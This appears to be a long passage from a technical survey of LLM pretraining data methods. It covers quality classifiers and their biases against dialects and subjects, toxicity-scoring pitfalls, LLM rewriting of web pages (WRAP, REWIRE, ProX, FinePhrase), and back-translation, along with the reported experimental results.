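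That approach spread because it was cheap and worked well. According to *GneissWeb*, a fastText classifier trained on carefully chosen examples can do better than a language model asked whether each document is useful. *GneissWeb* reuses DCLM's classifier and adds a second one trained partly on synthetic text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of models small enough for phones and laptops, lists textbook-style passages written by models among the good examples for its classifier.

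*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapted the two best-known classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, to other languages and trained models on the text each one selected. The choice of classifier made only a modest difference to the models' test scores.

### Lost dialects and subjects

A filter can lead to good test scores and still remove some varieties of English more often than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, appears in 12 training corpora. An automatic detector found it in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. They also ran 16 filters, including those of FineWeb-Edu, QuRating and DCLM, on web texts that the detector had classified as African American Language or mainstream white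 English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts.

The detector's errors weaken this evidence. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts it had flagged in C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Among the texts with the highest detector scores, the share was only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter ought to remove. The filter experiment used only texts with a high detector score, so some of the low filter scores were probably deserved. In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues used texts from known sources, including transcripts of real conversations. Most of the filters scored the transcripts above song lyrics and tweets, but the experiment included no transcripts of mainstream English for comparison.

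The dialect is clearly very rare in these corpora, but it is much less clear how much of the loss is due to filters reacting to dialect. Keeping more of the flagged text wouldn't solve the problem, because the native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. Developers who want real examples have to look for good sources and ask speakers to check them. Real examples matter even if users don't want a chatbot to answer in dialect, because they may still need it to understand them.

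Filters also narrow the range of subjects in a corpus. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study which sites ten filters kept, and concluded that some quality classifiers in effect filter by topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found the same tendency in FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They used it to score 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, and at the usual thresholds some subjects were heavily over-represented.

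An educational filter is partly meant to do this, and it helps on tests that resemble school exams. But it is a poor choice for a model that will mostly answer questions about travel or small businesses, subjects that Idahl and colleagues found such filters push out. One remedy is to rank pages within each subject, so that the best travel pages are kept even though the average travel page scores badly. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites work from 2021 in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks.

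### Scores that don't measure what they seem to

Filtering by a model's scores does not always help. Wiedmann and colleagues used their rubrics to rate every exchange in FineVision for formatting, relevance, how much the question depended on the image, and how well the image matched the question. They then trained models on the exchanges that passed various thresholds, on each score separately and then on all four together. These models generally did no better than one trained on the full dataset, which outperformed every model trained on data filtered by the combined scores.

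The distribution of scores helps explain this. For formatting, 97.2% of exchanges scored 4 or 5, so a threshold of 4 removed almost nothing and a threshold of 5 mostly separated good text from slightly better text. The two image scores tended to move in opposite directions. Captions scored high for depending on the image but low for matching the question, while charts showed the reverse pattern, so a filter requiring high scores on both would remove useful examples of each. The collection had also already been heavily cleaned. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own scores, and the result is not evidence against filtering in general.

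In other cases filtering works, but not for the reason people assume. The usual explanation for a classifier like DCLM's is that it finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

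s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web say how common such a document is among the good examples and in the unfiltered corpus. The score depends on the ratio of the two. A page of a kind that is rare among the good examples but ten times rarer on the web will outscore a page that is common in both. The filter therefore favours pages that are unlike ordinary web text, even if they aren't typical of the good examples.

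The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of a web corpus. Accuracy on a test of school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter, but the models did not steadily improve at predicting the good examples. For some sets of examples, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted them worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

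In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a filter to build a large set of good text, then used that set to train a second, stricter filter. A model trained on the large set scored 50.1%, and one trained on the second filter's top 1% scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtering can beat training on high-quality data directly, even when there is plenty of it. But the large set was filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully edited books or encyclopedias.

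They advise using quality filters to remove bad text rather than to search for a tiny perfect subset. That seems right, and it also limits the loss of unusual subjects and dialects.

### When the same tool filters and grades

A developer can miss these losses entirely if the tool that filtered the data also tests the finished model. The clearest case is Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. Researchers used it much as they now use language models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and counted 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

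Perspective made systematic mistakes. An early version scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97. A developer who filters with such a tool removes harmless text by the groups whose language it misclassifies and keeps some abuse in other languages. If the developer then uses the same tool to grade the successor model, the model scores better for avoiding that harmless language, and its abusive Hindi is rated harmless.

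The tool also changed without notice. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 models on a public benchmark. Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a partial record.

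Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on a literature review and acknowledge that no experiment has measured how much the errors grow over the whole cycle. But their reasoning is hard to fault and applies equally to language models used as judges. For instance, the FinerWeb classifier's precision and recall measure only how well it reproduces GPT-4o mini's judgements. The obvious protection is a test set labelled by people, including people whose language the filter might misjudge. It also helps to keep and read a sample of the deleted text.

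### Whether classifiers favour model-written text

If a classifier scores text higher when it sounds like a language model, filtering will add the external model's style to the corpus even though that model wrote none of it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz provide the most direct evidence. They instructed Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with three educational classifiers.

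| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral labels) | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron labels) | 1.18 | 1.59 |

The rewritten text scored higher in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents failed at a threshold of 3 before rewriting and passed afterwards. That is a large number of pages in a corpus of billions, and anyone who wanted to get a page into training data could rewrite it in the same way.

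Some of the higher scores may be fair. Rewriting removes menus and advertisements, so more of the 512 tokens the classifier reads are real content, and a clear explanation is more educational than a muddled one. To test whether the classifiers' training labels were too high, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 documents with FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. This suggests that the classifiers score too high partly because they learned from the external model's labels. But the researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the average gap across the web could be smaller.

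The experiment shows that presentation can change a score even when the facts are meant to stay the same. It didn't include Wikipedia-style versions written by people, so it doesn't show that the classifiers score text higher because a model wrote it. A bias towards a model's phrasing is more likely in DCLM's classifier, which was trained with GPT-4's answers as examples of good text, but the experiment tested three other classifiers. If DCLM's classifier has this bias, it will select more model-written pages as they become more common on the web.

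A developer who plans to both filter and rewrite a corpus should score the original pages before rewriting them. If the classifier scores only the rewritten versions, poor pages can pass because of their new style.

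## Rewriting documents into cleaner text

Filtering removes text from a corpus but does not fix faults in the pages it keeps. Rewriting can fix those faults, but it also adds the external model's own words to the corpus, in amounts that depend on the method. For example, a model that turns a news story into a mathematical word problem may write almost all of the resulting text used to train the successor model.

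### The procedure

The developer first decides which pages to rewrite. Su and colleagues sorted their corpus into five quality levels and rewrote text only from the top and bottom. They had Mistral NeMo paraphrase the lowest level, 403 billion tokens, to remove errors and clutter. They also ran 451 billion tokens of the best text through five different prompts to get more unique text rather than cleaner text. The middle levels held more than three quarters of the corpus, but the team left them out for lack of time and computing power.

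The developer then writes a prompt, tries it on a sample and sets a maximum passage length, because models tend to summarise long passages. Maini and colleagues found that their rewriter often lost information when given more than 300 tokens, so they set the limit there. Su and colleagues cut each page into chunks at line breaks, with a limit, including the instructions, of 512 tokens for a Wikipedia-style paraphrase and 2,000 for a condensed version. Shorter chunks also have a drawback, because a model that sees one chunk at a time can't use earlier chunks to work out who "she" refers to.

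A model picks each token at random from a set of weighted candidates, and two settings control how random the choice is. Temperature, T, rescales the model's raw score z for each candidate:

probability of token i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all candidates j)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives one word an 80% chance and another word 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 94% and 6%. The other setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose chances add up to at least a given share. If top-p is 0.9, the less likely word remains possible at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5, where the first word's chance alone exceeds 90%.

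Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used 1 in *Recycling the Web*. Both groups set top-p to 0.9. A low temperature makes the rewriter favor predictable wording, which probably reduces odd inventions but makes the outputs more alike.

After generating the rewrites, the developer discards the failures. Su and colleagues removed unfinished outputs and those under 50 tokens, stripped out stray formatting and introductions such as "Here is a paraphrased version:", and then rejoined the paraphrased chunks of each page. Nguyen and colleagues kept only the top 10% of their rewritten text, as scored by a quality classifier. Neither group checked individual rewrites against their sources before training on them.

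The last step is to train small models on the rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues did this for every prompt and rewriter they compared while developing FinePhrase, their dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. Each test model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. To measure how much scores varied by chance, they repeated two of their set-ups with different random starting points and data orders, for 72 runs in all. The standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.49 points, so a gap of a few tenths between two prompts is weak evidence that one is better.

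### Small programs that edit the page

The most cautious methods don't let a model write the final text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, introduced ProX, in which a small model writes a short program for each page and ordinary software runs it. The program can drop the page, delete a range of lines or replace one string of characters with another. The instruction for this kind of editing amounts to:

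Here is a page with numbered lines. List the commands that would remove its menus, advertisements and meaningless links, and leave everything else alone.

For the invented museum page, counting lines from 1, the program could be:

```
remove_lines(1, 7)
normalize("Tue to Sun", "Tuesday to Sunday")
```

This removes the menu and the garden furniture, keeps the Scots sentence, and adds nothing about fishermen. The replacement command could insert any text, but it is meant for small repairs.

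Models write such programs poorly without training. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3 models judge a sample of pages and write programs for the ones worth keeping. They checked the programs for syntax errors and excessive deletion, then fine-tuned models with as few as 300 million parameters on the examples. The fine-tuned models write a few commands instead of a whole page, so processing 60 billion tokens took only about 192 hours of computing on a single A100 chip. A model with 750 million parameters trained on the edited corpus scored 2.5% higher on average over ten tests than one trained on the raw corpus. Part of that gain came from dropping whole pages rather than from editing lines.

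*RefineX* (2025) describes another way to get training examples for a small editor. A large model first rewrites the page freely. Software then finds the smallest set of edits that would turn the original into the rewrite, and keeps only the deletions. If the large model removed a menu from a museum's page and added a detail about fishermen, the small editor would learn only from the removal. Keeping only deletions protects the source text very well, but the editor can't restructure a badly written sentence or produce a second version of a good page.

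### Paraphrase in a set style

WRAP, the method that Maini and colleagues proposed, goes a step further and replaces the wording. They tried four styles: English that a toddler could follow, Wikipedia's English, terse and difficult English, and a conversation of questions and answers. The Wikipedia instruction, in paraphrase, is:

Restate this paragraph in high-quality English, like the sentences on Wikipedia.

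That sentence includes no instruction to keep every fact or avoid adding new ones. To check for additions, Maini and colleagues used a model to convert each original and its paraphrase into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then compared the lists. The pairs were more alike than two halves of the same page, which suggests that the paraphrases stayed on topic, but this kind of check would probably miss a wrong date.

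Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on C4. Models trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4 on eight general tests. Adding rewrites of that half raised the average to 49.4, while training on all of C4 without rewrites gave 47.3. Rewriting the same pages therefore helped more than adding new ones. About two fifths of the gain came from a single test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased, which would mean that it added knowledge as well as changing the style.

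Maini and colleagues also tried simpler ways of varying the text, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting words at random. Models trained on the altered text were much worse at predicting new text than models trained on a mixture of original pages and paraphrases.

### Guided rewriting of poor pages

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to recover pages that quality filters throw away. Many such pages have something to say but say it badly or too briefly, and a paraphrase of a thin page is still thin. Their method, REWIRE, therefore has the rewriter improve the content as well as the wording. Their prompt runs to several hundred words and amounts to:

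This is an AI assistant's draft. The task is to work out what it was trying to do, write down how the best expert for that task would plan and question the work, and then write an improved version that is at least as long, reasons in more depth and leaves out digressions.

The length rule matters because a model that must remove noise from a page without shortening it has to add new material. In one published example, the original is a muddled article on surgery without blood transfusions, with Serbian search terms about heart monitors scattered through it. The rewrite removes the search terms and reads well, but it adds a claim that is not in the original, that such surgery lowers the risk of complications from transfusions.

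In another example, Llama 3.3 70B turned a spam page of random words and the repeated phrase "insert excel into onenote" into a tidy guide with three methods and numbered steps. Llama added everything except the topic. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that REWIRE can add knowledge, and they found that its outputs were less similar in meaning to their sources than Wikipedia-style paraphrases were.

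REWIRE text is useful training data when mixed with filtered web text. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 22 tests, using a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100. Filtered web text alone gave 42.0, and twice as much of it gave 42.5. Equal parts of filtered web text and REWIRE text gave 44.5. The mixture also did better on two measures of truthfulness and factual knowledge, so the invented content didn't do obvious damage overall. At 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, models trained only on REWIRE text had lower averages than models trained on filtered web text.

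Nguyen and colleagues also report that REWIRE beat Wikipedia-style paraphrases from Su and colleagues' dataset. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because they used the best tenth of their own rewrites but a random sample of the paraphrases. REWIRE also used a much larger model for rewriting. Its prompt may therefore explain only part of the difference in results.

### Questions, tables and tutorials

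The methods furthest from the source change the kind of document as well as the wording. Su and colleagues applied four such prompts to good pages, in addition to the Wikipedia paraphrase. They asked for a condensed version, a textbook-style restatement of the useful facts, a list of the key facts, or up to eight questions with answers. The instruction for the questions amounts to:

To rewrite a document as questions and answers, a language model should read the text and ask several kinds of questions, such as yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended. It should stick to facts in the text and give correct answers.

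Their software then attached the questions to the end of the passage. Niklaus and colleagues wrote four further prompts, for a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a table followed by one question, and a step-by-step tutorial. The table prompt, in paraphrase, reads:

Put the key information from this document into a table, then write one question that a reader could answer from it, and answer it.

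A model could use the museum page to make a two-row table of the founding date and opening hours, then generate a question about how many days a week the museum is open. The correct answer is six, but that number doesn't appear on the page.

Niklaus and colleagues compared these prompts with the older ones under the same conditions. Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, rewrote FineWeb pages that had scored 4 or 5 for educational value. Each model's training text was half rewritten and half original. The scores are averages over 12 tests, from reading comprehension to arithmetic.

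| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| DCLM (web text, no rewriting) | 13.77 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| REWIRE's guided rewrite | 13.72 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| List of facts | 13.11 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
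| The FineWeb source pages, no rewriting | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style restatement | 11.81 |

Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM as the baseline because it was the best existing dataset they tested. Only the five formats at the top of the table beat it, so a developer who already has DCLM gets little from plain paraphrases of FineWeb. But DCLM is a different collection of pages, and paraphrasing usually did improve the pages it was applied to. The Wikipedia style gained 1.3 points over the original FineWeb pages, and every prompt except the textbook restatement gained something.

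Niklaus and colleagues made the final dataset, FinePhrase, using their four new prompts and SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, where most of them work. Generating its 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours. They estimate that REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000. The table version of FinePhrase, mixed with good web text, scored 17.18, the highest of the four versions.

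### How large the rewriter needs to be

Nearly all of that saving comes from using a smaller rewriter. Nguyen and colleagues chose a model with 70 billion parameters because their method relies on the rewriter's knowledge and reasoning to fill gaps in poor pages. This is plausible, but they report no comparison with a smaller model. For plain paraphrase, Maini and colleagues found that rewriters with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters produced better training data than an older one with 13 billion. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* reported that the gains from a larger rewriter level off between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

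Niklaus and colleagues put the point even lower, at about 1 billion. They gave the mathematics prompt to five sizes of Gemma 3 and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each set of outputs. The table's last two columns show results from two of the 12 tests, SQuAD for reading comprehension and GSM8K for school arithmetic.

| Size of rewriter | Average score | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
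| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

The 1-billion-parameter rewriter has a higher average score than the 27-billion one, but only because of SQuAD. SQuAD is one of 12 tests in the average, so the smaller rewriter's 11.7-point lead there adds almost a full point to its average, and its overall lead is only 0.55 points. On the other 11 tests taken together, the largest rewriter is slightly ahead. Its mathematics problems were also better for teaching arithmetic, and GSM8K scores rise with each increase in rewriter size.

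Small rewriters still make more economic sense. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a larger successor model, with 6.2 billion parameters, the 1-billion and 27-billion rewriters scored nearly the same, at 16.85 and 16.69. A developer using the larger rewriter would pay several times more for a benefit that is hard to detect. The evidence that small rewriters are better is much weaker.

REWIRE's long prompt needed a somewhat larger model. The average rose from 13.73 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 14.58 with the 4-billion one, then slipped to 14.24 with the 27-billion one. This counts against the need for 70 billion parameters, but Niklaus and colleagues ran that test on good pages, and REWIRE is meant for poor ones. When they compared rewriters on poor pages, the 12-billion model beat the 1-billion model with only one of four simpler prompts. None of these studies tested small and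 large rewriters with REWIRE's prompt on poor pages. For ordinary paraphrase and conversion, a model of 1 to 8 billion parameters is a sensible place to start.

### Template collapse

The choice of model family mattered more than model size. Niklaus and colleagues tested six families at between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on their four new prompts. SmolLM2's text gave an average score of 16.55, and text from Alibaba's Qwen 3 gave the lowest, 14.49, though the two rewriters had the same number of parameters.

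Qwen 3 followed the instructions far better than SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems from each model, every Qwen output had a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In a sample of 10,000, 78.9% of Qwen's equations were correct, compared with 57.3% of SmolLM2's. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's mathematics problems contained no digits.

Niklaus and colleagues attribute this result to "template collapse", in which a rewriter's outputs are so uniform that the successor model soon has little left to learn from them. Of Qwen's 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. SmolLM2's outputs also varied more in length. Across the rewriters they tested, more rigid formatting was weakly correlated with lower scores (−0.29).

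Repetition is a risk, and a developer can easily measure it by counting different openings. But the variety of SmolLM2's openings probably isn't the main reason for its success. The ten characters that Qwen repeated were little more than the heading "Problem:", which a line of code could delete. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings, almost as many as SmolLM2, but its text scored only 14.72, while Falcon 3 had 476 and came second with 15.54. Niklaus and colleagues also suggest that SmolLM2 succeeded because its developers had included rewriting tasks in its fine-tuning, an explanation that fits at least as well.

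SmolLM2's mistakes may also have helped. In one published example, it received an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams and an instruction to write a mathematics problem. It instead wrote a question asking who Williams was and why he mattered, followed by a short factual answer. Such text is good practice for reading comprehension tests, where SmolLM2 had most of its advantage over the other families.

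### Gains on tests that resemble the training text

SQuAD gives a model a short passage and a question about it. Many of the rewritten documents have a similar form, with some facts followed by a question and its answer. This could explain why the mathematics prompt in FinePhrase raised the SQuAD score by 11.3 points over DCLM but the arithmetic score by only 1.5. The SQuAD gain accounts for about three fifths of that prompt's advantage in the overall average.

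Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on either filtered web text or Su and colleagues' question-and-answer data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects where guessing scores 25%, the models scored 25.1% with the web text and 38.0% with the question-and-answer data. Their averages across 22 tests were nearly the same, at 36.2 and 36.3. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the MMLU score rose because some of the generated questions were also multiple-choice. The two datasets also contained different web pages, which could have contributed.

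Maini and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Models trained on question-and-answer rewrites did better on question-answering tests than those trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites. When the researchers measured how well models predicted many kinds of ordinary documents, the best style depended on the kind of document.

Copied test questions would be a more serious problem. Niklaus and colleagues searched the training text for runs of ten words that also appeared in the tests. They found about 735 matching documents per billion tokens in their rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source pages and about 1,900 in REWIRE's dataset. Rewriting with their prompts didn't add obvious copies, but the rewritten text could still contain reworded test questions that this search would miss.

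Practice answering questions about passages has some value, because people do ask chatbots such questions. But it can raise a model's average test score without improving its knowledge or reasoning. Developers should look at each test score separately and include some tests that don't resemble any of the rewriting prompts.

In the same tests, the models trained on FinePhrase's formats did worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag, which uses everyday prose, and on PIQA, which covers how to do simple physical tasks. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the table format scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25 for DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between specialised knowledge and common sense, and attribute it to the narrower language of rewritten text.

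Most of this loss seems to come from the source pages. A model trained on the original educational FineWeb pages scored only 7.51 on HellaSwag, so the table format did no harm by comparison. The low score is consistent with the educational filter, which favors school subjects over everyday writing. Training on rewritten text alone did lower scores, and models trained only on Gemma's rewrites scored between 6.05 and 6.99 across the four formats. Mixing in original text made up for this, and a model trained on half original DCLM text and half tutorials reached 8.87.

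### Whether rewriting rescues poor sources

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2026) tested in Portuguese whether rewriting can repair bad pages, which would give developers far more text to use. It drew two samples of 10 billion tokens each from a corpus already scored from 0 to 5 for educational and scientific value. The good sample scored above 2.5 and the poor one between 0.5 and 2. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote both samples in styles modelled on WRAP's four.

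They then continued training two models that had learned mostly from English, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.1 billion. Some runs used the original and rewritten text together, about 40 billion tokens in total. Others repeated the 10 billion original tokens to reach the same length. The table shows each run's best average on 44 Portuguese tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

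| Training text | 7-billion model | 1.1-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages with rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Good pages only | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Poor pages with rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Poor pages only | 35.2 | 15.1 |

For the larger model, Almeida and colleagues found that rewriting good pages raised scores by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor pages raised them by only 0.5. The 3.4-point gain was measured after 30 billion tokens, when the model trained on repeated good pages had already passed its peak. Comparing the peak scores of the two runs gives a gain of 2.5 points. Training on rewritten poor pages always gave lower scores than training on good pages that had not been rewritten. This gap was widest on exam questions and tasks specific to Brazil, where a rewriter can't easily supply what the page lacks.

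Rewriting good pages also lowered the larger model's general-knowledge score, from 48.2 to 44.8. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the rewriter distorted some facts. The smaller model's scores showed no clear pattern, and training it on the untouched poor pages worked as well as training it on any of the other versions.

The runs with rewrites also had about four times as much unique text, so variety alone could have caused some of the gain. Almeida and colleagues reply that variety should then have helped both samples equally. That doesn't quite follow, because four versions of a useful explanation may well help a model more than four versions of an advertisement. They also ran each experiment only once.

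FinePhrase's results are similar. Niklaus and colleagues used the tutorial prompt to rewrite good and poor English pages, then mixed each set of tutorials with the pages it came from. The average score rose by 2.5 points for the good pages but only 0.8 for the poor ones. The tutorials made from poor pages helped more when mixed with good pages. Replacing half of a training set of good pages with them raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, while using tutorials made from good pages raised it to 14.30.

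Su and colleagues also replaced their lowest-quality pages with Wikipedia-style paraphrases, which raised the average score over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. However, the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and they suspect that the rewriter introduced misinformation.

About 82% of the rewritten documents that REWIRE added came from pages the filter would have discarded, which looks like the strongest evidence that rewriting can rescue bad pages. But Nguyen and colleagues kept only a tenth of the rewritten text, so their result doesn't show that a typical bad page is worth rewriting. Some pages, like the spam page about OneNote, also had no useful content to rescue, and what was useful in the rewrite came from Llama.

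The German phone model gives more encouraging evidence for rewriting pages that are only slightly below standard. *From Data to Device* describes a cut-off of 2 on a five-point educational scale, with pages scoring between 1.5 and 2 rewritten as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. In a short test run, a model trained only on those rewrites did as well as models trained on original pages that had passed the cut-off. Almeida and colleagues' poor sample went down to 0.5, so it probably included many pages with much less useful content. A developer with a limited budget should rewrite the good pages first, then those just below the cut-off, and leave out the worst.

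## Back-translation between languages and from texts to instructions

In back-translation, the external model writes only the input, so the successor model still learns to produce human-written text, unlike when it trains on rewritten pages. The method began in machine translation, and developers later used it to train chatbots.

### Machine-made input, human-made output

A developer who wants a German-to-English model usually has far more English text than translated text. Back-translating the museum's founding sentence gives this training pair:

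```
Input (machine):  Heringshändler gründeten das Museum 1911 im alten Zollhaus.
Output (museum):  Herring merchants founded the museum in 1911 in the old customs house.
```

Suppose the external model mistranslated "customs house" as "Haus der Bräuche" (house of traditions) instead of "Zollhaus". The successor model would learn that this odd phrase means "customs house", which does little harm because Germans rarely write it. But a model trained on the same pair in the opposite direction would learn to translate "customs house" as "Haus der Bräuche".

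Some errors in the input do more damage. If the German left out 1911, training would reward the successor model for producing a date it couldn't infer from the input, and the model might learn to add details when it translates.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, showed how well back-translation works for neural networks. They had 4.2 million sentence pairs for training an English-to-German model, and added 3.6 million more by having an existing model translate German sentences into English. The model's BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, rose from 22.8 to 25.7. Pairing extra German sentences with an empty input raised it by only 0.4 points.

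They also tested how much the quality of the machine-made input matters. Three models of different quality translated the same German text into English. The best scored 6 points higher than the worst, but the English-to-German models trained on their output differed by only 0.6 points. All three beat the model trained without back-translation by at least 2.4 points.

Back-translation helped even when it added no new human text. In Turkish-to-English experiments, back-translating new English text raised the average score by 2.7 points, while back-translating the English half of the existing training pairs raised it by 1.7. Having a second Turkish version of each English sentence seems to have made it harder for the model to memorise its small training set.

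### Why the most likely translation is not the best input

Translation models usually choose their words by beam search, which keeps a few promising partial translations at each step and ends with one that is close to the most likely. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) compared beam search with more random methods. They added 24 million back-translated German sentences to 5.2 million real pairs and trained English-to-German models. The table shows the models' average BLEU scores on five news test sets and the perplexity of the machine-made English, which is higher when the text is harder for a language model to predict. Human English had a perplexity of 75.

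| How the machine-made English was chosen | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No back-translation | 31.00 | – |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Random choice among the ten likeliest words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Random choice among all words | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with random noise added | 33.43 | 2,824 |

Beam search keeps picking the most common of several possible translations. The successor model quickly learned to predict the German from such regular English, and then had little left to learn. Edunov and colleagues argue that random sampling does better because it comes closer to the variety of real text. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding noise also helped, even though deleting, blanking out and swapping words produced English that no person would write, so making the input harder to work from seems to matter more than making it natural.

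Randomness can introduce errors. In one example, sampling put "Mr President" at the start of a sentence about fairness, though the German mentions no president. When the back-translating model had only 80,000 real pairs to learn from, it was already so poor that extra randomness did harm, and beam search worked better. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results from restricted sampling than from unrestricted sampling, the reverse of the order in the table. The best amount of randomness probably depends on the model. Developers can adjust randomness in a modern language model through temperature and top-p, but these experiments used older translation models and don't show which settings to choose.

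Back-translation also compares well with human translation. Edunov and colleagues started with 640,000 real sentence pairs and added more German text, translated into English by either a machine or humans. The machine translations gave 83% of the improvement that the human translations gave on a news test, and 67% on a more varied test.

### Languages with little text

Back-translation needs plenty of human-written text in the language the successor model will write, and many languages don't have it. The external model can write that text instead. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate English proceedings of the European Parliament into seven languages, producing over two million sentence pairs for each. This is forward translation, so the successor model learns to produce GPT-4o's wording.

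They fine-tuned two existing kinds of translation model on the pairs: OPUS-MT, which is fairly small, and Meta's larger NLLB. The scores are in ChrF, which works like BLEU but compares short strings of characters.

| From English into | OPUS-MT, before | OPUS-MT, after | NLLB, before | NLLB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Gaelic | 41.6 | 52.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Georgian | 42.7 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 52.8 |
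| Somali | 44.2 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Icelandic | 52.0 | 53.8 | 48.0 | 52.9 |
| Basque | 55.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Ukrainian | 60.1 | 57.0 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Macedonian | 64.5 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 62.3 |

How much a model improved depended more on how good it already was than on the quality of the translations. A Georgian speaker judged about 40% of the Georgian sample unacceptable, yet both Georgian models improved a good deal. The OPUS-MT models for Ukrainian and Macedonian got worse, even though native speakers gave over 92% of the sampled sentences in those languages a score of at least 80 out of 100. Bad Georgian can still help a model that is weak in Georgian, but a model that has already learned from plenty of real Ukrainian gets worse when trained on GPT-4o's translations of parliamentary speeches. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the test sentences, which could have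 inflated the gains.

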